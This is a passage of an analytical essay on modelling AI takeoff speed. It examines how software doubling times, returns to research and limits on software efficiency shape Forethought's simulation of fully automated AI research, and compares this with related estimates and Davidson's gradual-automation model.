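| About a million-fold (20 doublings) | 524 (44 years) | 5.5 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 11 |

Across its whole range, the doubling time changes the length of takeoff by a factor of 4 for both near and distant targets. The range of r, the returns to research, changes it by a factor of 2.7 for the nearest target and about 200 for the most distant. The two ranges have equal effects for a target about six and a half doublings away, or a 90-fold improvement. The doubling time therefore matters more for forecasting when AI will be somewhat better than the first automated researchers, while returns to research probably matter more for a target as distant as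 superintelligence.

These targets are hard to translate into abilities, but Forethought gives two reference points in effective compute, a related but not identical measure. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so the three years from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT correspond to a thousandfold increase. For a millionfold increase, Forethought cites Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that a developer might run 1,000 times as many AI copies, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable.

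The comparison partly reflects the ranges chosen, since r varies ninefold in the table and the doubling time only fourfold. Comparing the effect of a 1% change in each input removes that difference. Near r = 1.2, a 1% increase in r shortens the five-doubling takeoff by about 0.3% and the twenty-doubling takeoff by about 1.4%, while a 1% cut in the doubling time shortens either by 1%. The two inputs matter equally at between 13 and 14 doublings, an improvement of roughly 10,000-fold. The doubling time still matters more for smaller improvements and r for larger ones, but r becomes the more important input only after more doublings than the table suggests.

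Varying r can lengthen the projected takeoff far more than it can shorten it. When r is above 1, the sum can never exceed D/(1 − q), however distant the target, and raising r further shortens the takeoff by less and less. Even if improvements never got harder to find, so that r was infinite, the million-fold takeoff would last 2 months. When r is below 1, there is no limit on how long a distant target can take. In this example, evidence that r is higher than 1.2 could shorten the projection by at most three and a half months, whereas evidence that r is well below 1 could lengthen it from months to decades.

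### Delays in the feedback loop

All of this assumes that each improvement immediately helps produce the next. Ord distinguishes the doubling time from the generation time, the time it takes to go around the feedback loop once. A loop that doubles software in one second has the same doubling time as a loop that quadruples it in two, but the second loop takes longer to put its gains to use. Ord shows that growth cannot reach infinity in finite time if generation times have a minimum above zero. Li and colleagues reach the same result for a fixed delay in deploying improvements.

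Delays also make the length of takeoff less sensitive to the doubling time. Suppose that every doubling in the example required an extra week of waiting that better software could not shorten. The million-fold takeoff would last about 10 months instead of 5.5. Halving the doubling time would then shorten the takeoff by only 27%, because the waiting would remain.

A week may be optimistic, given that Chan and colleagues put current training runs at up to three months or more. But developers can improve an existing model repeatedly without retraining it from scratch, and they can use part of each efficiency gain to make training faster. Forethought models the second option by requiring training time to halve whenever the pace of progress doubles, which takes one extra doubling of software. The length of takeoff then remains proportional to the doubling time, because training time shrinks along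 with everything else. Ord doubts that training time could keep shrinking indefinitely and expects generation times to reach a minimum. The disagreement matters most for fast takeoffs, in which the later doublings would take days or hours.

Another simplification is holding p constant while the research workforce grows a million-fold. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that limits on parallel research could hold back the acceleration. Some problems have to be solved in sequence. Chan and colleagues also point out that economists have tested models of this kind only against growth of a few percent a year. In Forethought's central case, a small drop in p, from 0.3 to 0.25, would stop progress from accelerating, because r would fall to 1 with β fixed at 0.25.

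### Years of progress instead of months

Forethought's main output is how many years of progress at the recent pace fit into one year. This number depends on the doubling time in a different way.

With a recent doubling time of τ months, a normal year contains 12/τ doublings. If r is 1, the pace after automation stays constant at f times the recent pace, so a year contains 12f/τ doublings, f times as many as before. A speed-up of 8 therefore fits eight years of software progress into one year, whether the recent doubling time was 1.5 months or 6. Forethought attributes half of recent AI progress to software and half to compute, so it would count this as four years of overall progress.

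If r is not 1, the cancellation is only partial. The next table shows how many years of software progress the example produces in its first four months, the shorter of the two periods that Forethought reports. (A full year would be too long for the example, because with a 3-month doubling time and r fixed at 1.2, software becomes infinite after 11 months.)

| Recent doubling time | r = 0.4 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
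|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 0.9 | 2.7 | 4.7 |
| 3 months | 1.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 2.7 | 2.9 |

At an r of 1.2, a fourfold change in the doubling time changes the result by a factor of only 1.6. At an r of 0.4, the effect reverses, and a longer doubling time leads to more years of progress. When returns are low, each doubling slows the ones that follow. If software doubles less often, fewer of these slowdowns occur in the four months, and the pace stays closer to its initial level.

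"Three years of overall progress in one year" can therefore describe very different amounts of improvement. It means six years of software progress, which is 12 doublings if the doubling time is 6 months and 48 if it is 1.5 months. The first is a gain of about 4,000-fold, and the second is nearly 300 trillion-fold. But people have seen what three years of AI progress can do, and that doesn't depend on which estimate of the doubling time is right.

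## How are returns to research estimated, and how much do they depend on the efficiency rate?

Researchers normally estimate the returns to research, r, by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research input. A modeller can change the doubling time in the takeoff formula without changing r, but this is harder to justify because the estimate of r depends on the same efficiency rate.

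### Where the ratio comes from

The ratio follows from the law of motion for software, applied to the years before automation. Dividing that law by S gives the growth rate of software:

g = a R^λ S^(−β)

Suppose research input, R, has been growing at a steady rate g_R, and software has settled into steady growth as well. Then g is constant, so the right-hand side must be constant too. Growth in research input pushes it up by λg_R a year, and the growing difficulty of finding improvements pulls it down by βg a year. The two effects cancel only if λg_R = βg, which means that

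r = λ/β = g/g_R

For example, if efficiency doubles every 9 months and research input doubles every 12 months, efficiency doubles 1.33 times for each doubling of input, so r is 1.33.

When growth is steady, we can estimate only this ratio from the data, because any λ and β in the right proportion fit equally well. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) finds that US research input and productivity rose so closely together from 1948 to 2014 that 67 yearly figures are worth only about 3 for estimating the two exponents separately. The parallel-labour exponent, p, depends on λ alone, so the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for r. Ho and Whitfill call some published values of λ unrealistic because they are above 1. Chan and colleagues use 1.40, which is also above 1.

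The ratio can also be badly wrong when growth isn't steady. For Stockfish, an open-source chess program with unusually good records, Erdil and colleagues had 255 measurements of efficiency from 2013 to 2024 and used the number of tests its developers ran each day as the measure of research input. Efficiency grew 55% a year and testing grew 23%, so the simple ratio is 2.4. But when they fitted the full law of motion, allowing for random variation in progress, r came out at 0.83. At that value, 23% growth in testing would sustain only about 19% growth in efficiency. If the fit is right, most of Stockfish's progress was not the steady growth that the ratio assumes. Some of that progress came in a single jump in 2020, when the developers added a neural network to evaluate positions.

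### Published estimates

Most fields have much less data than chess. For four of these fields, Erdil and colleagues combined the law of motion with weak prior assumptions, a count of the authors publishing in the field, and a single doubling time. Most of the resulting estimates were close to the simple ratio. For computer vision, the ratio is 1.45 and the full estimate is 1.44.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) extended this method to language models, using the number of papers as research input. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) compared doubling times in several fields with growth in the number of researchers. It concluded that efficiency is probably growing faster than research effort, which would put r above 1.

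| Source | Field | Central r | Range | Research input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several | – | 1–4 | Researchers |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Tests per day |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | Authors |
| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | Authors |
| Erdil and colleagues | SAT solvers | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | Authors |
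| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | Authors |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Papers |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Papers |
| Forethought | AI software after automation | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Adjusted from vision |
| Tadepalli | Mainly inference efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Company staff |

(The ranges for chess and for Tadepalli's estimate are 95% intervals, and those based on authors or papers are 90% intervals. Forethought chose its range by judgement.)

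Most of the ranges include 1, so they don't settle whether automated research would speed up. Fast progress also does not imply a high r. SAT solvers, programs that search for a way to satisfy a set of logical conditions, have the highest r in the table even though their efficiency doubled only every two years, because the research effort behind them grew by less than 10% a year.

Some of these ranges are probably too narrow. Erdil and colleagues set the doubling time for computer vision at exactly 9 months, although the study that measured it gave an interval of 4 to 25 months. In the simple ratio, a doubling time of 4 months gives an r of 3.3, and 25 months gives 0.5. This range is wider than the published one, even though it reflects uncertainty in the efficiency rate alone.

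### Forethought's route from 1.4 to 1.2

Forethought starts from the estimate for computer vision, which it rounds to 1.4, and adjusts it to describe AI research after full automation.

| Adjustment | Change | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | – | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes AI more capable | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after pretraining | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
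| Hardware stays at one scale | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse before automation | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The first adjustment converts capability into numbers of researchers. Forethought estimates how many doublings in the number of AI researchers would be as useful as the capability gained from one doubling of training efficiency. Small machine-learning experiments suggest about 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5, so Forethought uses 2.

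For the same reason, Forethought also uses this factor of 2 to shorten its doubling time from 6 months to 3. If a doubling of training efficiency is worth only one doubling of researchers, both inputs change, with the doubling time going back to 6 months and r falling to about 0.6.

Multiplying by 9/16 replaces one measured doubling time with another. The starting estimate uses Epoch AI's 9 months for image classification, but some of that progress may have depended on growing hardware. Hernandez and Brown's study for OpenAI measured progress at a fixed level of performance, and Forethought puts its doubling time at 16 months. Starting with the 16-month figure would make the first number 0.8 instead of 1.4, and the remaining adjustments would lead to the same 1.7.

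The choice between two measurements of progress on the same kind of task therefore cuts r by almost half. Without this step, the final r would be about 2.1. The correction may also be too large. Davidson later used invented numbers to illustrate how to correct for hardware growth, and his correction lengthened a doubling time only from 7 months to 9. A correction of that size would leave the final r at about 1.6.

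Forethought does not make the same correction to the pace of progress in its model, which still uses a 3-month doubling time derived from estimates of 8 or 9 months. Correcting the pace as well would lengthen the doubling time from 3 months to 5.3 and lengthen takeoff in proportion, unless the estimate of the initial speed-up already allows for fixed hardware.

The efficiency rate also enters the last step, where a faster rate lowers r instead of raising it. Forethought assumes that software is about ten orders of magnitude from its effective limits and that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches them. Starting from 1.7, r falls by 0.17 for each order of magnitude. Forethought allows for about three orders of magnitude of progress by 2030, which lowers r by about 0.5.

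If efficiency were improving twice as fast, r would be 3.4 before this step. But software would also be six orders of magnitude closer to its limits by 2030, and r would end at only about 1.4. If efficiency were improving half as fast, r would end at about 0.7. So a fourfold range of rates would produce only a twofold range of r. But if AI fully automates research before 2030, r will follow the measured rate more closely, because software will have used up less of its room for improvement.

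Forethought also estimates returns from gains in running efficiency alone, ignoring capability. It lowers the initial 1.4 to about 1, because better training improves running efficiency less than it improves training efficiency. It then raises the result to between 1 and 2 to allow for other ways to run models with less compute, such as storing parameters with less numerical precision. Tadepalli's 1.07, which is also based mainly on running efficiency, is near the bottom of that range.

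### Changing the rate and r together

Suppose that research input has been growing by 0.86 log points a year, or about 2.4-fold, a figure Tadepalli uses that comes from the growth of staff at AI companies. Tadepalli's low, central and high values for the efficiency rate are 0.42, 0.92 and 2.02 log points a year. The table shows the takeoff formula's result for each value, with an initial speed-up of 8, a p of 0.3 and a target 20 doublings away, or a million-fold improvement.

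| Efficiency rate (log points a year) | Doubling time (months) | r | Takeoff if r changes too | Takeoff if r stays at 1.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 19.8 | 0.49 | 65 years | 44 months |
| 0.92 | 9.0 | 1.07 | 20 months | 20 months |
| 2.02 | 4.1 | 2.35 | 4 months | 9 months |

Across a 4.8-fold range of efficiency rates, the length of takeoff varies 4.8-fold if r is held fixed, but about 190-fold if r changes with the rate.

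In the slow case, the first doubling takes 2.5 months and each later doubling takes 24% longer than the one before, so the twentieth takes about 13 years. In the fast case, the first doubling takes about 16 days and each later one is 11% shorter than the one before. The cases differ because slow progress from rapidly growing research effort is evidence that improvements are getting harder to find. With p fixed at 0.3, the exponent β, which measures this difficulty, is 0.61 in the slow case and 0.13 in the fast one.

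These numbers are an illustration rather than a forecast, because they assume that r stays constant for all 20 doublings and that software never approaches its limits. The slow case also assumes that nobody adds any compute for 65 years. But the effect also appears around the central case, where a 1% increase in the efficiency rate shortens takeoff by 1% if r is fixed and by about 2.7% if r rises with it.

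The effect is smaller for nearby targets. For a 32-fold improvement, or five doublings, takeoff ranges from 20 to 2.1 months when r changes and from 12 to 2.5 months when r stays fixed. The range is still about twice as wide when r changes.

Whether the estimate of r should change depends on why the efficiency rate is in doubt. If someone infers efficiency from prices and mistakes shrinking profit margins for better software, the true rate is lower than the measured one. Research effort is the same, so the estimate of r should fall too. But if efficiency improved twice as fast in one period as in another because research effort also grew twice as fast, both periods imply the same r, and only the starting pace of the takeoff should change.

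Models that take r from one study and the efficiency rate from another can hide the connection between the two. *GATE* (2025), a description of Epoch AI's model of AI automation and the economy, takes an r of about 1.25 from Erdil and colleagues and separately sets the current growth rate of software at 70% a year. Changing the 70% would make software progress faster or slower in the model but leave r at 1.25, even if the reason for the change also cast doubt on r.

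### What counts as research input

Growth in research input, the denominator of the ratio, is also uncertain. A doubling time of 9 months gives an r of 1.45 in the simple ratio for computer vision but 1.07 in Tadepalli's estimate. The whole difference comes from research input, which grew by about 0.64 log points a year in the first case and 0.86 in the second. Tadepalli's range for input growth is 0.64 to 1.15. Across that range, with the efficiency rate held at 0.92, r falls from 1.44 to 0.80 and takeoff in the example lengthens from 13 to 39 months.

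One difficulty is deciding whose work to count. Language models use residual connections, which owe much to computer vision research, so counting only papers about language misses some of the work behind them. Counting only one company's staff misses the academic research it draws on. Ho and Whitfill think research effort has probably grown more slowly in universities than in AI companies, in which case including universities would lower the growth of input and raise the estimate of r. But they also note that ideas from outside the companies may be less useful, because nobody knows whether they will work at the scale of the largest models.

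The choice of input measure matters most in a young field. Erdil and colleagues point out that a narrow measure, such as the number of people working on the leading projects, can grow far faster than a broad one because it starts from a much smaller base.

Measuring research input by headcount also assumes that all researchers are equally productive. A company that more than doubles its staff every year may have to hire people who are less experienced than its current staff. If average productivity fell by 10% a year, input growth would be about 0.75 rather than 0.86, and the central r would rise from 1.07 to 1.22. If the companies were attracting better researchers over time, r would be lower than 1.07. Total staff numbers also include people in sales and administration, whose share may change as a company grows.

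Experiment compute is harder to deal with, because it has grown even faster than staff. Ho and Whitfill made a second estimate of r that uses OpenAI's staff and spending on compute from 2022 to 2025. Staff grew by 0.85 log points a year and compute by 1.3, while the efficiency of training grew by about 1.1. They gave compute a weight of 0.67, roughly its share of research spending. The ratio is then

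λ/β = 1.1/(0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 0.96

Dividing by staff growth alone would have given 1.29. Counting compute as an input therefore moves the estimate from above 1 to below 1, with no change in the efficiency rate.

Even the estimate of 0.96 applies when labour and compute grow together. In a takeoff with fixed compute, only labour grows. If labour has a weight of one third, r for labour alone is one third of 0.96, or about 0.3. Ho and Whitfill calculate that this correction would put all their estimates below 1. The correction depends on how easily labour can replace compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimate this in two ways in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* and get opposite results.

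Forethought's correction for the same problem is much milder, reducing r only from 4 to 3. Its model gives labour and experiments equal weight, so if both had grown equally fast in the past, the correction should have halved r. Forethought argues that the most important experiments are about as large as the training runs of leading models. Those runs have grown along with the supply of compute, so companies can't run many more of these experiments than before. In Forethought's model, cutting r by a quarter is right if useful experiment compute has grown about a third as fast as labour, but no one has measured that growth.

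### When AI already does some of the research

A further problem with an efficiency rate measured in 2026 is that AI systems did part of the work that produced it. Tadepalli notes that AI companies already report that using AI speeds up their research. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, contributors to OpenAI's coding tool Codex added very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from about 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI regards this as a sign that AI is making them more productive.

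Staff numbers don't include this extra labour. If AI help is growing, research input is growing faster than headcount, so dividing efficiency growth by headcount growth makes r too high. Suppose efficiency doubles every 6 months, or 1.39 log points a year, while staff grow by 0.86. The ratio gives an r of 1.6. But if AI also raised each researcher's productivity by a factor of 1.5 during that year, input really grew by 0.86 + 0.41, or 1.27, and r is only 1.1. If AI had instead made researchers 1.5 times as productive throughout the year, headcount would still have given the right growth rate for research input.

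The initial speed-up from full automation depends on how much AI already helps with research in the baseline period. Forethought's median speed-up of 8 compares software progress after full automation with progress in 2020–2024, when AI did little of the research. If AI has already made progress 1.5 times as fast by 2026, full automation would add only a further speed-up of 5.3. Multiplying the 2026 rate by 8 would count the factor of 1.5 twice.

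Together, the two errors can shorten the projected takeoff by more than half. Suppose efficiency would double every 9 months without AI help, and AI has shortened this to 6. If a modeller uses the 6 months both to set the starting pace and to estimate r, and then applies the full speed-up of 8, r is 1.6 and 20 doublings take about 8 months. The same 20 doublings take 20 months if the modeller uses the 9 months for both, or uses the 6 months as the starting pace with a speed-up of 5.3 and an r of 1.07.

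Forethought notes that AI help before full automation also uses up the easier improvements. If AI systems have already sped up research a great deal by the time they can do all of it, software will be closer to its limits and r will be lower than older data suggest.

A modeller can avoid the double counting by taking efficiency and staff growth from the years before AI did much research, and measuring the speed-up from the same years. But older data may miss real changes in how quickly software improves. Ho and Whitfill suggest that reasoning models may have marked one such change, and the steeper fall in OpenAI's pretraining error since early 2026 may be another. To include these changes without overstating r, researchers would need to know how much of the recent progress came from AI labour, which staff counts don't measure.

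## What does the simulation of fully automated AI research show?

Forethought's simulation, which Davidson and Houlden published in August 2025, runs the takeoff many times with different values for the starting pace, r and the limit on how good software can get. Each run begins at full automation, when 30 AI systems working at 30 times human speed replace each researcher at an AI company, so research labour grows 900-fold at once. From then on, compute stays constant and nobody pauses the work to understand it, check its safety or assess legal risks.

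The starting point is partly a matter of convenience. If the simulation began with only 10 times as much labour, the takeoff would start slowly, and growth in compute, which the model leaves out, would cause much of the acceleration. If it began with 100,000 times as much, a large part of the takeoff would already have happened.

Forethought samples four inputs:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
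| Initial speed-up | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research (r) at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to effective limits (years of AI progress) | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Parallel-labour exponent (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The distance to effective limits has a uniform distribution. The other three are uniform on a logarithmic scale, which gives r a 58% chance of starting above 1. Forethought fixes the recent doubling time of software at 3 months, so it is not in the table.

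Forethought attributes half of recent AI progress to software, so software alone has to double eight times to match one year of overall progress. The median limit is therefore 88 doublings away.

With every input at its median, the first doubling takes 11 days. Progress then speeds up by only a third, from 8 to almost 11 times the recent pace. After 15 doublings, r drops below 1 and progress starts to slow, but the first year still contains about 35 doublings, or 4.4 years of AI progress. So in the central case, most of the acceleration comes from the initial jump in research labour, not the feedback loop.

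### Where the 3 months come from

To allow for improvements made after pretraining, Forethought shortens the measured doubling time for training efficiency from 8 or 9 months to 6. Some reduction is clearly right, but its size is a judgement. As a rough check, Forethought also assumes that effective compute grows tenfold a year and that software accounts for half of that growth on a logarithmic scale, which implies that training efficiency doubles every 7.2 months. Chan and colleagues, including Davidson, later used a newer estimate of 4.5 months for training efficiency. Six months is a reasonable figure between the two.

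The next step, from 6 months to 3, is more doubtful because it assumes that each doubling of training efficiency is equivalent to two doublings in the number of AI researchers. Half a doubling comes from running a model of the same ability with less compute. The other one and a half come from using the efficiency gain to train a more capable model instead, and that figure depends on how much research improves when the researchers are smarter.

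Davidson tested this number in the online discussion of Forethought's paper. His assumptions imply that ten times as much effective training compute makes research progress 4 times as fast. A different calculation, based on a survey of AI researchers and on Ryan Greenblatt's estimate of how much compute separates good experts from the best, gave only 2.2 times. With p at 0.3, a doubling of training efficiency would then be worth about 1.1 doublings of researchers, and the doubling time of software would be 5.3 months instead of 3. The 2.2 is probably too low, because Greenblatt assumed that some of the extra compute goes into running more and faster copies.

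Chan and colleagues count a doubling of training efficiency as one doubling of researchers, although they call this assumption potentially questionable and say it is unclear how to weigh efficiency against capability. If the assumption is right, the doubling time goes back to 6 months, r falls to about 0.6, and the central case produces 2.1 years of progress in the first year instead of 4.4.

The 3-month figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 6 months. Combining Chan and colleagues' 4.5 months with Forethought's factor of two gives a shorter figure, while dropping that factor gives a longer one.

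### The speed-up as a stand-in for the doubling time

Forethought never varies the doubling time, but its simulation includes a lot of uncertainty about how fast software improves at the start. The simulation divides the recent doubling time by the initial speed-up, so as the speed-up ranges from 2 to 32, the length of the first doubling ranges from a month and a half down to 3 days. Fixing the speed-up at 8 and varying the recent doubling time from 0.75 to 12 months would produce the same spread. This 16-fold range is twice as wide as the 8-fold range, from 3 to 24 months, that covers most measured doubling times of algorithmic efficiency.

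Sampling the doubling time as well would therefore add less uncertainty than the wider range of outcomes suggests. If the doubling time varied from 1.5 to 6 months, independently of the speed-up, the longest possible first doubling would be 64 times as long as the shortest, instead of 16 times. But extreme values of both inputs rarely occur together, so the standard deviation of the logarithm of the first doubling's length would rise by only 12%.

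The range for the speed-up is wide because the evidence for it is thin. Forethought tried several methods:

| Method | Speed-up of software progress |
|---|---|
| Five AI researchers estimate the total effect | 10 |
| The same researchers estimate each source of speed-up separately | 28 |
| Researchers estimate how much less compute would slow them down | 21 |
| The *AI 2027* scenario, for AI that matches the best human coders | 5 |
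| The *AI 2027* scenario, for AI that matches the best human researchers | 417 |
| Forethought's equations with median inputs | 15 |

Forethought uses a deliberately conservative median of 8, which is lower than all but one of these. Davidson's *Speed-up calculator* gives a still lower figure, 3.3, for the case where r is below 1 and compute keeps growing after automation. That figure describes a lasting change in the pace of software progress rather than the immediate jump, so it can't replace the 8 directly. Substituting it anyway would give about two years of progress in the first year in the central case.

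The speed-up and the doubling time are therefore interchangeable in calendar time, but not in the years of progress that Forethought reports. Either halving the speed-up to 4 or lengthening the doubling time to 6 months produces a first doubling of about 23 days and about 19 doublings in the first year. Those 19 doublings count as 2.4 years of progress with the lower speed-up, but 4.9 years with the longer doubling time, because they would have taken twice as long at the old pace.

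### Results

| Progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

Forethought is more confident in the rough picture than in the numbers. Over a full year, AI progress could easily be more than 3 times as fast as it has been recently and might be more than 10 times as fast, but 30 times would take a major change in how AI works. These figures exclude compute growth, which Davidson guesses would add half a year to a year of progress to the first year.

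Forethought also plots the takeoff with one input changed at a time. Doubling the initial speed-up makes everything happen twice as fast and doubles the peak pace. With a higher r, progress accelerates more steeply and for longer, and with more distant limits, software levels off at a higher point. The next table gives figures from running the model's equations with every input but one at its median. It also varies the recent doubling time, which Forethought's plots leave out.

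| Input changed | Values | Progress in the first year (years) | Time to a million-fold improvement (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.4 | 6.1 |
| Initial speed-up | 2 / 32 | 1.1 / 6.7 | 25 / 1.5 |
| r at the start | 0.4 / 3.6 | 1.0 / 11 | 1,310 / 2.6 |
| Distance to limits | 6 / 16 years | 3.4 / 5.2 | 7.0 / 5.9 |
| p | 0.15 / 0.6 | 4.3 / 4.5 | 6.8 / 5.1 |
| Recent doubling time | 1.5 / 6 months | 2.9 / 4.9 | 3.1 / 12 |

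The value of r has the largest effect on both outputs, followed by the initial speed-up. The doubling time changes the wait for a million-fold improvement by a factor of four, as it would without limits. Its effect on years of progress is smaller and in the opposite direction, so faster recent progress makes the takeoff look less dramatic by that measure. With a doubling time of 1.5 months, software doubles 47 times in the first year instead of 35, but it gets closer to its limits, where r is lower, and each doubling represents less time at the old pace.

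The parallel-labour exponent hardly matters in the central case because r starts close to 1. It matters more when r is high or low.

### How limits hold back a high r

Because r falls steadily to zero at the effective limits, it drops below 1 after software has covered a fraction 1 − 1/r₀ of the distance to them, where r₀ is the starting value of r. That is a sixth of the way if r starts at 1.2, and 72% of the way if it starts at 3.6. Software also covers the distance faster when r is high. With r starting at 3.6 and the other inputs at their medians, the takeoff delivers ten years of progress in under three months, then nearly stops because only one more year of progress remains before the limits. Raising r further would bring software to the same point slightly sooner.

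Lukas Finnveden worked out how much this matters for the headline results by rerunning the model with different settings. In the discussion of Forethought's paper, he reported the chance of at least ten years of progress within one year:

| Change to the model | Chance |
|---|---|
| None | About 20% |
| No limits on software | About 60% |
| r always starts at 3.6 | About 60% |
| r stays constant until software reaches its limit | 33% |

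Without limits, the result depends mainly on whether r is above 1. With r at 3.6, it depends on whether the limit is at least ten years away, which is true in 60% of draws. Multiplying the chances of these two conditions gives 36%, close to the 33% for a constant r. Letting r decline along the way lowers the result to about 20%. Changing the initial speed-up moved the result by only 5 to 10 percentage points, so a similar error in the starting pace would barely change this forecast.

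If r stays at 1, software has to improve at least 6 times as fast as before to fit three years of progress into one. Forethought's range gives this a 60% chance. Finnveden found that r was still somewhat more important than the speed-up, but a high or low speed-up could determine the outcome when r was near 1. The limits lowered the chance by only 5 to 10 percentage points.

The steady decline of r is an assumption, and nobody has data on how r changes over many orders of magnitude of software progress. Forethought says that returns might stay about the same until software is within a factor of ten of its limits, or collapse much earlier if further progress needs enormous experiments. Davidson suspects that the model overestimates how long r stays above 1 when it starts high. If r were 4 today and software were 15 orders of magnitude from its limits, he would see a good chance of r falling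 below 1 after only a few orders of magnitude of progress, whereas in the model it would stay above 1 for more than 11.

### How far away are the limits?

Forethought estimates the distance in two parts. The human brain performs about 10^24 operations in a lifetime of learning, and Forethought supposes that training the first AI to automate research would take 10^28. On these figures, AI training could become about 10,000 times (four orders of magnitude) as efficient before it matched human learning. To allow for uncertainty, Forethought uses a range of two to six orders of magnitude.

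Forethought then adds four to ten orders of magnitude for improvements beyond the brain. The largest comes from data. By language-model standards, a person sees far too little data for the number of connections in a brain, and correcting this might give a 10-fold to 100,000-fold gain. People also spend only a small part of their lives learning what is relevant to their work, and often learn from mediocre explanations. This brings the total to 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. Since effective compute has grown about tenfold a year, Forethought treats this as 6 to 16 years of progress.

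Several readers thought this range was too narrow. One asked why Forethought estimated the gain from fundamental improvements to the brain's learning algorithm at 3- to 30-fold when known physics would hardly rule out 3 million-fold. Davidson agreed that the real uncertainty was much wider than the simulation's. Finnveden also found an addition error. The high estimates for improvements beyond the brain added up to 14 orders of magnitude, but Forethought had written 12 and then lowered that figure to 10.

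Davidson then raised that figure from 10 to 16 and reran the simulation. The chance of at least three years of progress hardly changed. The chance of at least ten years rose from roughly 15% to about 25%, and the chance of fitting 15 years into four months rose from about zero to about 10%. He thought 16 was too high but a reasonable choice.

Historical evidence doesn't settle the question. Davidson noted that researchers had not confidently found efficiency gains much larger than 100-fold at a fixed level of AI performance. Finnveden replied that such studies measure the compute needed to reproduce an old result, which must soon reach a minimum, rather than how much better a system one can build with the same compute. He also pointed out that the cost of transistors fell by about eight orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005. I think the wider range is better, but it mainly affects the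 most extreme outcomes.

### Sampling r and p separately

Forethought samples r and p instead of calculating r from p and β, the exponent for how quickly improvements get harder to find. Because r equals p divided by β, a high draw for p implies a high β as well.

Davidson and Houlden defend this by pointing out that the best evidence is about r, not about p or β separately. Suppose we estimate from the data that r is 2. If we then learn that p is higher than we thought, β must also be higher, or the model would no longer fit the data. Sampling p and β independently would produce many combinations that contradict this evidence. The argument is sound, but the range for p still has very little support.

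Adding the doubling time to the simulation as an independent input would be a mistake, because evidence of slower software progress usually lowers r as well. The table compares changing the doubling time alone with changing r too, keeping the other inputs at their medians. Where r changes, its values come from Forethought's method, which gives about 0.7 if software progress is half the measured rate and 1.4 if it is double.

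| Recent doubling time | Million-fold improvement if r stays at 1.2 | Million-fold improvement if r changes too |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 3.1 months | 2.4 months |
| 3 months | 6.1 months | 6.1 months |
| 6 months | 12 months | 56 months |

Sampling r and the doubling time independently would miss most of the effect on slow takeoffs. A fourfold range of doubling times produces a fourfold range of takeoff lengths when r is fixed, but a 23-fold range when r changes with the doubling time.

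### Retraining and a gradual start

Forethought ran two variants of the simulation. In one, developers use some of their software gains to shorten training runs. In the other, AI's contribution to research grows over five years instead of arriving all at once, starting with a 10% increase in the pace of software progress and rising to the full speed-up.

| Result | Main simulation | With retraining | With a gradual start |
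|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years within one year | 56% | 57% | 59% |
| At least 10 years within one year | 17% | 19% | 32% |
| At least 3 years within four months | 41% | 41% | 48% |
| At least 10 years within four months | 12% | 14% | 24% |

Retraining makes surprisingly little difference. It slows the acceleration while r is above 1, but it also slows the later deceleration, because developers can let training runs get longer again as progress slows.

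The gradual start nearly doubles the chance of ten years of progress in one year, but Forethought also changed the inputs. Because this version models progress before full automation directly, Forethought raised the median r from 1.2 to 1.7 and moved the limits three years further away. Davidson told a reader that these changes outweighed the change to the model itself. With the original inputs, the gradual version produces a slower takeoff than the main simulation, as expected, since a gradual process should use up easy improvements before full automation arrives.

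## What do models with gradual automation show?

In the gradual version of Forethought's simulation, AI takes five years to reach its full effect on research, however fast software is improving. Other models tie automation to effective compute, so faster efficiency growth also makes automation happen sooner. An early example is the Full Takeoff Model, from Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy. Takeoff in this model runs from 20% to 100% automation of cognitive tasks, so it ends roughly where Forethought's simulation begins.

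### Distance and speed

In Davidson's best-guess scenario, AI can do 20% of tasks after training with the equivalent of 10^32 operations using 2020 algorithms, and all of them after 10^36. Takeoff time is roughly this distance, four orders of magnitude, divided by the average speed at which effective compute grows. A set of slides about the model, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, gives three cases with a slightly shorter median distance:

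| Case | Distance (orders of magnitude) | Speed (orders of magnitude per year) | Takeoff (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Median | 3.5 | 1.3 | About 3 |
| Conservative | 8 | 0.5 | 16 |

At the median speed, varying the distance across its eightfold range gives takeoffs of 0.8 to 6.2 years. At the median distance, varying the speed across its fourfold range gives takeoffs of 1.8 to 7 years.

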